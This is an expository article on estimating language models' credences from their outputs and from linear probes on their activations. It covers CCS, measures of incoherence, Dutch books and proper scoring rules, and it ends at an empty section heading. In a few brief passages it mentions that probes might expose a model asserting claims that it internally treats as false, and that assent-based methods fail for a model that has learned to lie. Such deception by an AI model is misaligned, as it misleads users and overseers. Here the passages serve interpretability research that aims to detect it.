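# Probing language models for coherent and decisive probabilistic beliefs

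## What it means for a language model to hold a credence

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, written as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in rain tomorrow is fairly sure it will rain, and someone with a credence of 0.5 thinks rain is as likely as not. Philosophers and statisticians use the idea to describe people. Researchers have recently applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and developed ways to estimate how probable a model takes a claim to be. A reliable estimate would help users decide how far to trust an answer, and might also reveal when a model asserts something that it internally treats as false.

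The estimate is hard to check when researchers don't have the correct answers to compare it with. They then need properties that good credences should have whatever the facts are. The work described here uses two such properties. Credences should be coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability, and decisive, meaning they clearly favor one answer.

### Activations and probes

A language model takes in a text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe the steps in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. The model first converts each token into a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a series of layers, and each layer moves information from earlier tokens to later ones and then transforms every token's list separately. The prediction depends only on the last token's list at the last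 layer, so information from earlier in the text can affect the prediction only by reaching that list. The numbers at a given layer are the model's activations. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, has 32 layers, each with 4,096 activations per token.

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and outputs a probability. The usual kind is linear. It multiplies each activation h by a weight w, adds up the products and a constant b, and maps the sum to a number between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function σ:

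q = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a toy model had only two activations, 0.8 and −1.2, and the probe had weights 2 and −1 and constant −0.8. The sum is 1.6 + 1.2 − 0.8 = 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88. The weights define a direction in the space of activations. Texts far along it get a probability near 1, and texts far the other way get one near 0. Training adjusts only the probe's weights and constant, not the language model. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) explains the preference for linear probes. A linear probe succeeds only if the information already lies along a single direction in the activations, whereas a more flexible classifier could score well with complicated boundaries even if it doesn't.

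### Three places to read a credence from

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) illustrates ways to measure a model's confidence with the claim that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. One can ask the model how confident it is, and an answer of "75%" is a stated probability. One can also present the claim, ask "True or False?", and look up the probability that the model assigns to "True" as the next token. A related method is to ask who directed the film a hundred times and count how often the answer is Fincher. With plain random sampling, the frequency of that answer approaches the model's output probability for it, so counting is mostly a slower way to read the output probabilities. The remaining option is to apply a probe to the model's activations.

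Keeling and Street doubt that any of the output-based methods reliably tracks a credence, even if models have credences. A stated probability is one draw from a distribution, and the next draw may differ. Counts depend on the temperature, a user-set number by which the software divides the model's raw token scores before converting them into probabilities. If "True" leads "False" by one unit of raw score and no other token matters, the probability of "True" is 0.73 at temperature 1, 0.88 at temperature 0.5 and 0.62 at temperature 2, though the model's opinion of Fincher has presumably not changed. Keeling and Street suggest temperature 1, the typical training value, as the non-arbitrary choice. A harder problem is that output probabilities attach to tokens rather than to propositions, as credences do.

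Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a bridge between the two, which they name the Minimal Assent Connection. Put the question "Is it the case that p?" to the model. Add up the probabilities of all replies that assent ("yes", "sure", "indeed") and call the sum as(p). Do the same for replies that dissent and call it ds(p). The credence is then

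cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Dividing by the combined probability of assent and dissent removes replies that do neither, such as a refusal to discuss the topic. If a model gives probability 0.36 to assent, 0.09 to dissent and the rest to evasions, its credence is 0.36/0.45 = 0.8. In practice one can count only "yes" and "no", but how well this approximates the full sums varies between models. The sums exclude replies such as "I am quite sure that p", because whether a model's expressions of certainty match its credence is a separate question, and counting them would settle it by definition. Hofweber and colleagues call the result revealed belief, and they accept that the method fails for a model that has learned to lie.

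If the three sources measured one underlying quantity, they should agree. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared stated confidence, probes and agreement among sampled answers in five Qwen2.5 models, on factual questions and mathematics. Stated confidence had almost no correlation with the other two (0.086, where 1 is perfect agreement), while probes and sampling agreed moderately in most settings. Even two forms of stated confidence, a score from 0 to 100 and a choice among five verbal labels, correlated at only 0.126. When asked for a score, the models gave 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, but in about a quarter of those cases they declined to answer the question when a wrong answer carried a penalty.

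These were small models, with at most 7 billion parameters, and size or capability seems to matter. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a latent belief from many of each model's responses, then tested how much of that belief's predictive power a single stated probability could recover. The share was over 90% for the best models and much lower for weak ones. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) supports a middle position. In Gemma 3 27B, linear probes on the activations just before the answer explained 39% of the variance in the model's verbal confidence and 58% of the variance in a separate, calibrated confidence score. The study concludes that both measures lose information from a richer internal state. There is also no settled ranking of the sources. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier comparisons that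 variously favoured stated confidence, token probabilities and sampling agreement, and shows that the best source can depend on how one measures, even for identical answers.

### Why look inside

Established ways of eliciting a person's credences include offering bets and paying forecasters by a rule under which they expect to earn the most by reporting honestly. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a language model cannot collect the money and may not care about it, but that researchers can inspect all of its internal numbers, which nobody can do with a person.

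A model trained to imitate text also tends to continue a text full of errors with more errors, because that is the likely continuation. Its output may then repeat a falsehood from the prompt while its activations still mark the claim as false. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* by placing wrongly answered questions before the real one. The accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of a probe on its activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This evidence is suggestive but narrow, since the misleading prefix had little effect on the outputs of most of the six models in the study. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) found a possible mechanism in *Overthinking the Truth*. They showed models either correct or incorrect examples and decoded predictions from intermediate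 layers. Early layers behaved much the same in both cases. After a "critical layer", accuracy with the incorrect examples declined, and this seems to be partly because late components copy the false information forward. Disabling those components reduced the effect.

Models may encode information that they don't output, even without a misleading prompt. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions and measured how often each scoring method ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. A linear probe outperformed every score based on token probabilities, by a relative margin of 40% on average (57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama). For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

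When a probe outperforms a model's stated answers, the model does not necessarily know more than it shows. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that where models generate their own answers, a simple baseline with ten features of the visible answer text matches or beats probes on hidden states, so a probe may be picking up what an attentive reader could also find in the output. Information that is present may also go unused. Goel and colleagues planted a wrong intermediate result in chains of arithmetic. In all five model variants, a probe could tell corrupted from clean contexts almost perfectly (given one of each, it scored the corrupted one higher more than 98% of the time), while the models' stated confidence took only two values, which had the same error rate. Yet the same probe was close to chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong. Gaps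 between probes and outputs need not involve deception, either. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) traced them mainly to different prediction pathways inside the model and found only a few cases of deception.

The most serious caveat is that activations can drift along with the output. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) identified a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true from false answers to general questions, then tested it on replayed conversations in which a chatbot comes to claim consciousness or spiritual powers. General facts, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, were still classified correctly. On the topic of the conversation, however, the classification reversed, so that the activations marked false answers as factual. Lampinen and colleagues had chosen the direction to be robust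 to an instruction to answer everything with its opposite, but this did not prevent the reversal. Reading earlier layers would not have avoided it either, because it appeared as soon as the direction became readable, about a third of the way through the layers. A science-fiction story clearly framed as fiction had a much weaker effect. Probing activations can therefore recover what a misleading prompt suppresses, but a probe that works on isolated questions may give the wrong reading deep into a conversation about the claim being probed.

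### Four properties to keep apart

*How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) defines a list of credences as coherent if some single probability distribution could produce all of them. For a credence q in a claim and q′ in its negation, this means q + q′ = 1. The pair (0.7, 0.5) is incoherent because it sums to 1.2, while (0.5, 0.5) and (0.95, 0.05) are coherent.

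Decisiveness is how far credences lie from 0.5. The pair (0.95, 0.05) is decisive, while (0.5, 0.5) is the least decisive coherent pair. Indecision is not a fault in itself, since, as Hess and Levine remark, 50% is a coherent belief about a coin flip.

Accuracy, unlike coherence and decisiveness, depends on whether the claims are true. It is how close credences are to the truth values, which are 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. A standard measure is the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences, for which lower is better. Suppose a model's credences in a claim and its negation are (0.95, 0.05). If the claim is true, the pair scores 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005. If the claim is false, the same coherent and decisive pair scores 1.805, far worse than the 0.5 that (0.5, 0.5) scores in either case.

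Calibration also depends on the facts, but it is measured over many claims at once. Credences are calibrated if about 70% of the claims given 0.7 are true, and likewise for other values. A method can be calibrated without being accurate. One that outputs 0.5 for every claim and every negation is coherent and perfectly calibrated, because exactly half of those statements are true, but it doesn't help tell the true ones from the false ones. Ghosh and colleagues found a milder case. On 842 questions, of which the models answered about 28% correctly, stated confidence had a smaller calibration error than sampling agreement (0.037 against 0.070), largely because it stayed near 28%. But sampling agreement was twice as good at separating right answers from wrong ones, and it had the better Brier score.

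### Whether a model ought to be coherent

Hofweber and colleagues distinguish the arational, to which norms of rationality do not apply, from the irrational, which falls short of norms that do apply. Their example of the arational is a toaster, which nobody faults for incoherence. They ask whether these norms apply to language models, and answer that it depends on training.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that a belief is a state that is defective if it is false. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text have a different function, which is to get the next token right. Because the training text contains contradictions, a model that has learned it well might assign more than 0.5 to both a claim and its negation without failing at prediction. Further training for truthfulness gives the internal states the function of being true, and the norms of coherence then apply to them.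 Hofweber and colleagues concede that this step is a weak point, because human raters reward what they believe to be true, which may not be close enough to the truth itself.

For a model that does aim at truth, they rely on an argument by the philosopher James Joyce. For any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set with a lower, and therefore better, Brier score whatever the facts are. For example, a credence of 0.7 in a claim and 0.5 in its negation scores 0.34 if the claim is true and 0.74 if it is false. The coherent pair (0.6, 0.4) does better in both cases, scoring 0.32 and 0.72.

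Herrmann and Levinstein would dispute part of this. They argue that we cannot infer how a system works from what it was trained to do, and that a text predictor may track truth as a means to good predictions. Hofweber and colleagues reply in effect that truth would still be only a means, and that a useful falsehood would serve such a predictor equally well. The dispute matters in practice because, if norms of coherence don't apply to a purely predictive model, its actual credences may well be incoherent, and a method that searches its activations for the most coherent signal could miss them. Even in a model tuned for truthfulness, a contradiction is hard to interpret, since it might be a failure of rationality or an accurate reflection of contradictory training text.

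Hofweber and colleagues treat the condition cr(p) = 1 − cr(not p) as a norm for credences rather than part of their definition. If coherence were part of the definition, no model's credences could fail a test of it. Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements for a belief-like representation: coherence, accuracy, uniformity across topics, and use by the model.

### The CCS loss

Burns and colleagues turned coherence and decisiveness into a training objective in 2022. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), starts from contrast pairs, two texts that assert and deny the same claim. The question "Are cats mammals?" followed by "Yes" and the same question followed by "No" form such a pair. A probe reads the activations for each text and outputs q and q′. Training then adjusts the probe, without any correct answers, to minimise the average over all pairs of

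(q + q′ − 1)² + min(q, q′)²

The first term, which Burns and colleagues call the consistency loss, penalises incoherence and is zero exactly when the two credences sum to 1. The second, which they call the confidence loss, penalises indecisiveness and is zero only when at least one of the two credences is 0. The loss needs both terms. With only the first, a probe could reach zero loss by outputting 0.5 for every text, which carries no information. With only the second, it could do so by outputting 0 for every text, rejecting both each claim and its negation.

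| Credences (q, q′) | Incoherence term | Indecisiveness term | CCS loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.5) | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (0.95, 0.05) | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

Most of the incoherent pair's loss comes from its indecision, and the incoherence adds only 0.04. The formula is also symmetric, so swapping the two credences in the last row leaves the loss at 0.0025, even though the probe is then 95% sure of the opposite answer. Low loss therefore cannot be used to tell which answer is true, and Burns and colleagues had to determine by other means which end of the probe's scale meant "yes".

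In December 2024 Hess and Levine generalized the formula to I(q) + J(q), where q is now a list of credences, I is any measure of incoherence and J is any measure of indecisiveness. The list may cover many related claims, such as "warm", "rainy" and "warm and rainy", whose probabilities constrain one another in more ways than the probabilities of a claim and its negation do.

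## Mathematical results on measuring incoherence

Researchers need a measure that detects every possible conflict among a model's credences in a list of related claims. Suppose a model's credences about tomorrow's weather are 0.6 for "warm", 0.7 for "rainy" and 0.2 for "warm and rainy". None of these is odd by itself. But the probability of "warm or rainy" equals the probability of "warm" plus that of "rainy" minus that of "warm and rainy", so these credences imply a probability of 1.1, which is above the maximum of 1.

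### The coherent set

A world, in this setting, is one complete way for the claims to turn out true or false. The weather claims allow four worlds. With 1 for true and 0 for false, and the claims in the order "warm", "rainy", "warm and rainy", they are:

- warm and rainy: (1, 1, 1)
- warm and dry: (1, 0, 0)
- cold and rainy: (0, 1, 0)
- cold and dry: (0, 0, 0)

The list (1, 1, 0) is not a world, because a day that is warm and rainy makes the third claim true.

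A probability distribution gives each world a weight of at least 0, and the weights sum to 1. The probability of a claim is the total weight of the worlds in which it is true. A list of credences is therefore coherent exactly when it is a weighted average of worlds. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the worlds, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, credit this description to the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti.

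For the weather claims the coherent set is a tetrahedron with the four worlds as its corners. Hess and Levine list the inequality that belongs to each face:

- P(both) ≥ 0
- P(both) ≤ P(warm)
- P(both) ≤ P(rainy)
- P(warm) + P(rainy) − P(both) ≤ 1

The credences (0.6, 0.7, 0.2) satisfy all of these except the last, which they violate by 0.1, so they lie just outside one face of the tetrahedron. With more claims, the coherent set becomes a polytope, a flat-sided shape in more dimensions. Its corners are usually much easier to list than its faces.

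### Incoherence as a distance

Incoherence can now be defined as the distance from a list of credences to the coherent set. Hess and Levine start from a function ℓ(p, q) that compares two credences in a single claim. They add it up over all n claims and take the smallest total that any coherent list p can achieve:

L(p, q) = ℓ(p₁, q₁) + … + ℓ(pₙ, qₙ)

L*(q) = the minimum of L(p, q) over all coherent p

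The coherent list that achieves the minimum, p*, is the projection of q. *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017) traces this idea to a 2006 paper by Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi, who proposed merging several experts' forecasts by changing them as little as coherence allows.

With squared error, ℓ(p, q) = (p − q)², the projection is the nearest point in Euclidean distance. The three weather credences have equal weight in the violated inequality, so the correction divides the excess of 0.1 equally among them. It lowers "warm" and "rainy" by 0.033 each and raises "both" by 0.033, giving (0.567, 0.667, 0.233). The incoherence is 3 × 0.033², or about 0.0033. The new credences match a distribution that assigns probability 0.233 to warm and rainy, 0.333 to warm and dry, 0.433 to cold and rainy, and 0 to cold and dry.

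Hess and Levine prove in their Theorem 1 that there is a single nearest coherent list if ℓ meets some mild conditions and at least one coherent list has a finite loss. The important condition is that ℓ is strictly convex in p, which means that its value midway between two different points is lower than the average of its values at those points. A nearest list exists because the coherent set is closed and bounded, and a continuity condition on ℓ ensures that the minimum is reached. There is only one because if two lists were both nearest, their midpoint would also be coherent, and strict convexity would make it nearer than either. The absolute difference |p − q| is not strictly convex, and it can give more than one nearest list. For example, credences of 0.7 in a claim and 0.5 in its negation can be repaired by lowering the 0.7 to 0.5, lowering the 0.5 to 0.3, or sharing the reduction between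 them, and the total change is 0.2 in every case.

The first CCS term is the case of squared error for one claim and its negation. Coherent pairs have the form (p, 1 − p), and the one nearest to (q, q′) has p = (q + 1 − q′)/2. Both credences then move by half of the excess q + q′ − 1. With ℓ(p, q) = 2(p − q)², the loss is

2 × ((q + q′ − 1)/2)² + 2 × ((q + q′ − 1)/2)² = (q + q′ − 1)²

### Squared error and the two KL divergences

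Squared error treats a change from 0.50 to 0.52 like a change from 0.97 to 0.99, although the second cuts the probability of being wrong by two thirds. Binary KL divergence is more sensitive near 0 and 1:

f(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

It is the extra surprise that someone with credence q should expect if the true probability is p. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened. Its transpose swaps p and q, so f°(p, q) = f(q, p).

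For a claim and its negation, Hess and Levine show that both versions are close to

(q + q′ − 1)² / ((1 − q + q′)(1 + q − q′))

when the excess is small. The pairs (0.51, 0.51) and (0.97, 0.05) both sum to 1.02, and the CCS term is 0.0004 for each. Under either KL version the loss is still about 0.0004 for the first pair but about 0.0026 for the second. A probe trained with KL would therefore be under more pressure to get its confident answers consistent.

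The two versions differ more when many credences conflict or the conflict is large. The table gives the projection under each loss in three cases.

| Credences to repair | Squared error | Binary KL | Transposed KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, rainy, both: 0.6, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.567, 0.667, 0.233 | 0.561, 0.666, 0.227 | 0.562, 0.665, 0.227 |
| Three estimates for the same claim: 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
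| Three claims of which exactly one is true: 0.1, 0.6, 0.99 | 0, 0.305, 0.695 | 0.01, 0.11, 0.89 | 0.04, 0.30, 0.66 |

The choice hardly matters for the weather example, but repeated estimates show the difference clearly. A coherent list must give the same claim the same credence each time, so the projection has to merge 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 into one number. Transposed KL and squared error both give the average, 0.3. Binary KL takes the geometric mean of the odds, q/(1 − q). The odds here are 1/9, 3/7 and 1, and their geometric mean is 0.36, which corresponds to a probability of 0.27. In general, binary KL gives more weight to extreme estimates and produces more extreme results. In the last row, it lowers the credence of 0.99 only to 0.89, while transposed KL lowers it to 0.66.

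The appropriate version depends on where the estimates come from. Hess and Levine recommend binary KL for someone who wants to repair their own beliefs and expects a logarithmic score. They recommend the transpose for independent sources, because of a maximum-likelihood result. Suppose each source has watched a number of independent trials and reports the frequency it saw. Minimising transposed KL, with each source weighted by its number of trials, then gives the coherent probabilities that make these reports most likely. Readings from different layers of one model are hardly independent observations, so this argument for averaging applies poorly to probes. The choice made little difference in one small test, where Hess and Levine merged two simple rules for guessing a hidden letter in a five-letter word, one based on the letters before it and one on the letters after. Binary KL ranked the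 right letter first about 34% of the time and the transpose about 33%.

Binary KL also has a practical drawback when a probe outputs exactly 1 for both a claim and its negation. Every coherent pair is then infinitely far away, so there is no projection, whereas the transposed loss stays finite.

### Guaranteed betting losses

Another way to measure incoherence is to treat each credence as a price at which the model will both buy and sell a bet. If the model's credence in "rainy" is 0.7, a bettor can pay 0.7 to receive 1 if it rains, or receive 0.7 and pay 1 if it rains. A Dutch book is a set of such bets that gives the bettor a profit in every world. De Finetti proved that credences are coherent if and only if no Dutch book against them exists. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, stresses the value of the "if and only if". If no Dutch book exists, the credences are consistent with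 some probability distribution, so no other test of coherence on the same credences could find a fault.

Here is a Dutch book against the weather credences. The bettor sells a third of a unit of "warm" and a third of "rainy", and buys a third of "both". This brings in (0.6 + 0.7 − 0.2)/3 = 0.367. What happens next depends on the weather:

- If it is warm and rainy, the bettor pays out two thirds and receives one third, for a net payment of 0.333.
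- If it is warm and dry, the bettor pays 0.333 on "warm".
- If it is cold and rainy, the bettor pays 0.333 on "rainy".
- If it is cold and dry, the bettor pays nothing.

The profit is 0.033 in the first three worlds and 0.367 in the last, so the bettor is guaranteed at least 0.033. The bets correspond to the face of the tetrahedron that the credences violate. Hess and Levine show that, in general, each face corresponds to a bet, and a bookmaker only has to check one bet per face to cover all possible bets.

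To turn the size of the profit into a measure, one has to limit the stakes, since a bettor who doubles every stake doubles the profit. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, limit the total to one unit. The largest guaranteed profit is then the solution of

maximise over b: the minimum over worlds w of b₁(w₁ − q₁) + … + bₙ(wₙ − qₙ)

subject to |b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1

where bᵢ is the stake on claim i, negative for a sale, and wᵢ is 1 if the claim is true in world w and 0 otherwise. This is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem for which efficient standard software exists. Andrews and Sarkar apply it to the stated forecasts of real models.

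Suppose the prices are made coherent by adjustments chosen to keep the largest one as small as possible. The largest guaranteed profit equals that largest adjustment. In the weather example, the coherent list (0.567, 0.667, 0.233) differs from the model's prices by 0.033 in every entry. No set of bets guarantees a profit at the coherent prices, and changing each price by 0.033 adds at most 0.033 to a bettor's profit per unit of stake. A bettor therefore can't guarantee more than 0.033 per unit of stake at the model's prices, and the bets above reach this limit.

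For the general proof, Andrews and Sarkar first let the bettor's opponent choose a distribution over worlds instead of a single world. This doesn't help the opponent, because the bettor's average payoff can't be lower than the payoff in the worst world. The minimax theorem then lets them reverse the order, so that the opponent chooses first and the bettor responds. The bettor's best response is to put the whole unit on the claim where the model's credence is furthest from the distribution's probability, so the opponent chooses the distribution that minimizes this largest gap.

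Other limits on the stakes lead to other distances. De Bona and Finger (2014), in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, show that if each separate stake may be as large as 1, the largest guaranteed profit equals the smallest possible sum of adjustments, which is 0.1 in the weather example. They point out that computer scientists had been measuring distances and philosophers betting losses without noticing that these were often the same quantity. However, some limits that seem harmless leave incoherence undetected, since some incoherent credences allow no Dutch book if the bettor may only buy one unit, sell one unit or abstain.

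The limit also affects comparisons between sets of questions. Credences of 0.6 in a claim and 0.5 in its negation exceed their permitted total by 0.1, as the weather credences do. But with one unit of total stake, the guaranteed profit is 0.05 for the pair and 0.033 for the weather, because the bettor has to spread the stake over three weather claims instead of two. Andrews and Sarkar note that the measure depends on which events one asks about and never falls when one adds more. A model that scores 0.01 on one set of questions and 0.02 on another was therefore not necessarily more coherent on the first.

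### What projection does for accuracy

The results so far don't depend on whether the claims are true. Scoring rules bring in truth by penalising a forecast once the outcome is known. A rule is proper if a forecaster minimises the expected penalty only by reporting their actual credence. Predd and colleagues illustrate this with a credence of 0.6. Under squared error, which is proper, the expected penalty for an honest report is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, and a report of 0.65 raises it to 0.2425. Under absolute error, which is not proper, the expected penalty for an honest report is 0.48, and a report of 0.65 lowers it to 0.47.

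Predd and colleagues prove that, under any continuous proper scoring rule, for every incoherent list of credences, some coherent list has a lower total penalty in every possible world. They also prove that if a list is coherent, no other list does at least as well in every world. James Joyce's argument for coherence, which concerned the Brier score, is an instance of this result.

The proof uses the projection p*. For squared error, take the plane through p* at right angles to the line from q to p*. The whole coherent set lies on this plane or on the far side of it from q, because otherwise some coherent point would be nearer to q than p* is. Every world is a corner of the coherent set, so moving from q to p* brings the credences closer to every world. The Brier score is the squared distance to the actual world, so the move lowers the score whichever world is actual. For other proper rules,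 Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a Bregman divergence, a generalised distance derived from the rule, and the same inequality holds.

The weather credences behave as the theorem predicts:

| World | Brier score of (0.6, 0.7, 0.2) | Brier score of (0.567, 0.667, 0.233) | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and rainy | 0.890 | 0.887 | 0.003 |
| Warm and dry | 0.690 | 0.687 | 0.003 |
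| Cold and rainy | 0.490 | 0.487 | 0.003 |
| Cold and dry | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.070 |

Hess and Levine state the guarantee in terms of their measure, L*(q), which is 0.0033 here. The improvement is at least L*(q) in every world and exactly L*(q) in the first three.

The distance used to measure incoherence has to match the scoring rule, or the guaranteed improvement in score can fail. Each proper scoring rule has its own distance ℓ(p, q), the expected extra penalty for reporting q when the true probability is p. This is squared error for the Brier score and binary KL divergence for the logarithmic score. Suppose two wordings of one claim get credences of 0.01 and 0.5. Minimizing binary KL replaces both with 0.091. If the claim is true, the logarithmic score improves, but the total Brier score worsens from 1.23 to 1.65.

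Projection is guaranteed to improve incoherent credences, but the results can still be inaccurate. In the warm and dry world, incoherence accounts for 0.0033 of a total penalty of 0.69, or less than half a percent. The rest remains after projection, because coherent credences can also be far from the truth. If the day turns out warm and rainy, someone who gives 0.5 to all three claims gets a penalty of 0.75, much lower than that of the projected credences. Coherence also doesn't help to choose between two coherent lists, since each has a lower penalty than the other in some world.

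The guarantee also applies only to the total error, so individual credences can become less accurate. On a warm and rainy day, projection worsens the credence in "warm" by lowering it from 0.6 to 0.567, and does the same to "rainy". The gain on "both" outweighs these losses. If a probe's readings are correct for two claims and badly wrong for a third, projection will spread part of the error to the correct readings.

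Later work extends the link between bets and scores. *Dominating countably many forecasts* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2014) studies infinitely many forecasts, and *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) covers conditional credences, such as a credence that it will be warm if it rains. Predd and colleagues left open whether the link holds for discontinuous scoring rules.

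### Many claims, wordings and layers

A general measure of incoherence lets researchers use probes on more than contrast pairs. Hess and Levine propose replacing the first CCS term with L* for a much longer list of credences. They would write m sentences for each of n related claims and train a separate probe on each of k layers. Every probe gives a credence for every sentence, so the list has n × m × k entries. Three weather claims in four wordings, read at 32 layers, give 384 credences. A coherent list must assign the same credence to a claim in all its wordings (paraphrase consistency) and at all layers, and the credences for different claims must be consistent with each other. The coherent set still has only four corners, because extra wordings and layers add no new worlds.

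The method uses several claims because a signal that happens to satisfy q + q′ = 1 might not also satisfy the rule for "warm or rainy". If beliefs are whatever obeys the laws of probability, then more laws should narrow the search. The method uses several layers because Hess and Levine suspect that a model's beliefs, where it has any, arise from a bundle of heuristics that sometimes conflict, and that each probe picks up one of them. If L* is near zero, the heuristics agree, and one might say that the model has a belief. If L* is large, the model may have no belief on the matter, or the probes may have missed the right heuristics, and L* alone doesn't show which. Training on a term like L* is feasible in principle. Where the projection varies smoothly enough, one can compute the gradient of L* as though p* were fixed, so each training step consists of finding p* and then moving the probes'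 outputs towards it.

One difficulty with longer lists is that the result depends on which credences are included, even when some of them follow from others. Hess and Levine give an example with two experts who are each coherent but disagree. Only one of them has stated a probability for a certain event, 0.2. Under binary KL, the merged probability is 0.25 when the loss counts only what the experts stated, and 0.46 when it also counts everything that follows from their statements. Hess and Levine therefore develop losses that give the same result however an expert chooses to express the same information. A researcher who treats layers as experts faces the same choice about which credences to include.

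The other difficulty is that, for a model that predicts text, wording is often evidence about the claim, and it is then unreasonable to require equal credences across wordings. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, imagines training text by two equally common authors, one of whom asserts a claim while the other denies it. The first writes formally 80% of the time and the second informally 80% of the time. A perfect predictor of this text gives the claim a credence of 0.8 in a formal context and 0.2 in an informal one. The credences in the claim and its negation sum to 1 in each context, but a bettor who buys half a unit at 0.2 and sells half a unit at 0.8 is sure to gain 0.3. Dragonevskiy concedes that the predictor has made no mistake, since style really is evidence about the author. But users choose their style freely, and their choice is not evidence about whether the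 claim is true. More data would not remove the gap, because the training objective never compares the two contexts. This makes precise the worry that contradictory training text may leave a purely predictive model without coherent credences. Andrews suggests a more modest standard: fixing one role for the model, such as a weather forecaster, and testing coherence only within it.

### The cost of a full check

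Hess and Levine compute the projection by starting with equal weights on all worlds and adjusting them by gradient descent until the loss stops falling. The running time grows roughly with the number of credences times the number of worlds. This is manageable for four worlds, but n logically independent claims allow 2ⁿ worlds, which is more than a billion for n = 30. The linear program for the Dutch book has the same problem because it needs one constraint per world.

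A cleverer method probably won't remove this obstacle in general. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988) proved in *Probabilistic Satisfiability* that deciding whether a list of probabilities is coherent is NP-complete. No known method solves NP-complete problems in time that grows only polynomially with their size, and one exists only if P = NP. The problem is hard even when every credence is 1. The list is then coherent exactly when some world makes all the claims true, and deciding whether such a world exists is the satisfiability problem, the standard NP-complete problem. If a list is coherent, however, there is a short proof of it. A coherent list of m credences needs positive weight on at most m + 1 worlds, so one can write down those worlds and their weights and let anyone check the sums.

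Checking coherence stays hard even when each claim involves at most two basic statements, a restriction that makes satisfiability easy. Georgakopoulos and colleagues show this with a colouring puzzle. Each point in a network has credence 1/3 of being red, 1/3 of being green and 1/3 of being blue, and it is certain that no point has two colours and that linked points differ in colour. If a valid colouring exists, rotating its colours gives two more, and equal weights on the three colourings produce all the credences. If no valid colouring exists, no probability distribution can produce them. Deciding whether the credences are coherent therefore amounts to deciding whether three colours suffice for the network, which is a known hard problem.

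These are worst cases. If the links between the basic statements form a tree, with no loops, the two-statement problem becomes easy. De Bona and Finger report that methods that add worlds to the linear program only as needed can handle thousands of probabilities. Researchers who write their own questions can also keep the number of worlds small.

The alternative is to check small groups of claims. Dragonevskiy considers bettors who may combine at most k claims at a time, and shows that the best such bet can be found in polynomial time for any fixed k. The guaranteed profit never decreases as k grows, and it reaches its full value when the bettor may use all the claims. Finding a guaranteed profit at a small k therefore proves incoherence, but beliefs that pass the check may still be incoherent when more claims are combined.

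The weather credences pass every check on two claims at a time. "Warm" at 0.6 and "rainy" at 0.7 are compatible, and "both" at 0.2 is below each of them. If the negations get 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8, the first CCS term is also exactly zero for all three contrast pairs. Only a check on all three claims together reveals the conflict. Checks on larger groups can miss conflicts in the same way. If exactly one of ten candidates will win and each gets a credence of 0.08, any nine of these credences are coherent, because the tenth candidate could have the remaining probability. All ten together are incoherent, because they sum to 0.8 instead of 1.

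A check that covers only a few claims at a time can also detect incoherence but greatly understate it. Suppose a model gives 0.52 to "warm and rainy", 0.50 to "warm and dry" and 0.80 to "warm". The first two sum to more than 1, and a bettor restricted to pairs of claims can secure a profit of 0.01. But they also imply a credence of 1.02 in "warm", and a bettor who uses all three claims can secure 0.073. De Bona and Finger use credences of this kind to prove that no measure of incoherence can be zero only for coherent credences, change smoothly, and be unaffected by any claim that belongs to none of the smallest incoherent groups. Here "warm" belongs to no such group, since the other two claims are incoherent without it, yet most of the profit available from all three claims depends on including it.

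Dragonevskiy extends the theorem of Predd and colleagues to partial repairs, which project credences onto the larger set of credences that pass a given small check. Every world passes the check, so the same geometric argument applies. The projection improves the Brier score in every world, even though the repaired credences may still be incoherent.

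## Mathematical results on measuring indecisiveness, and where it conflicts with coherence

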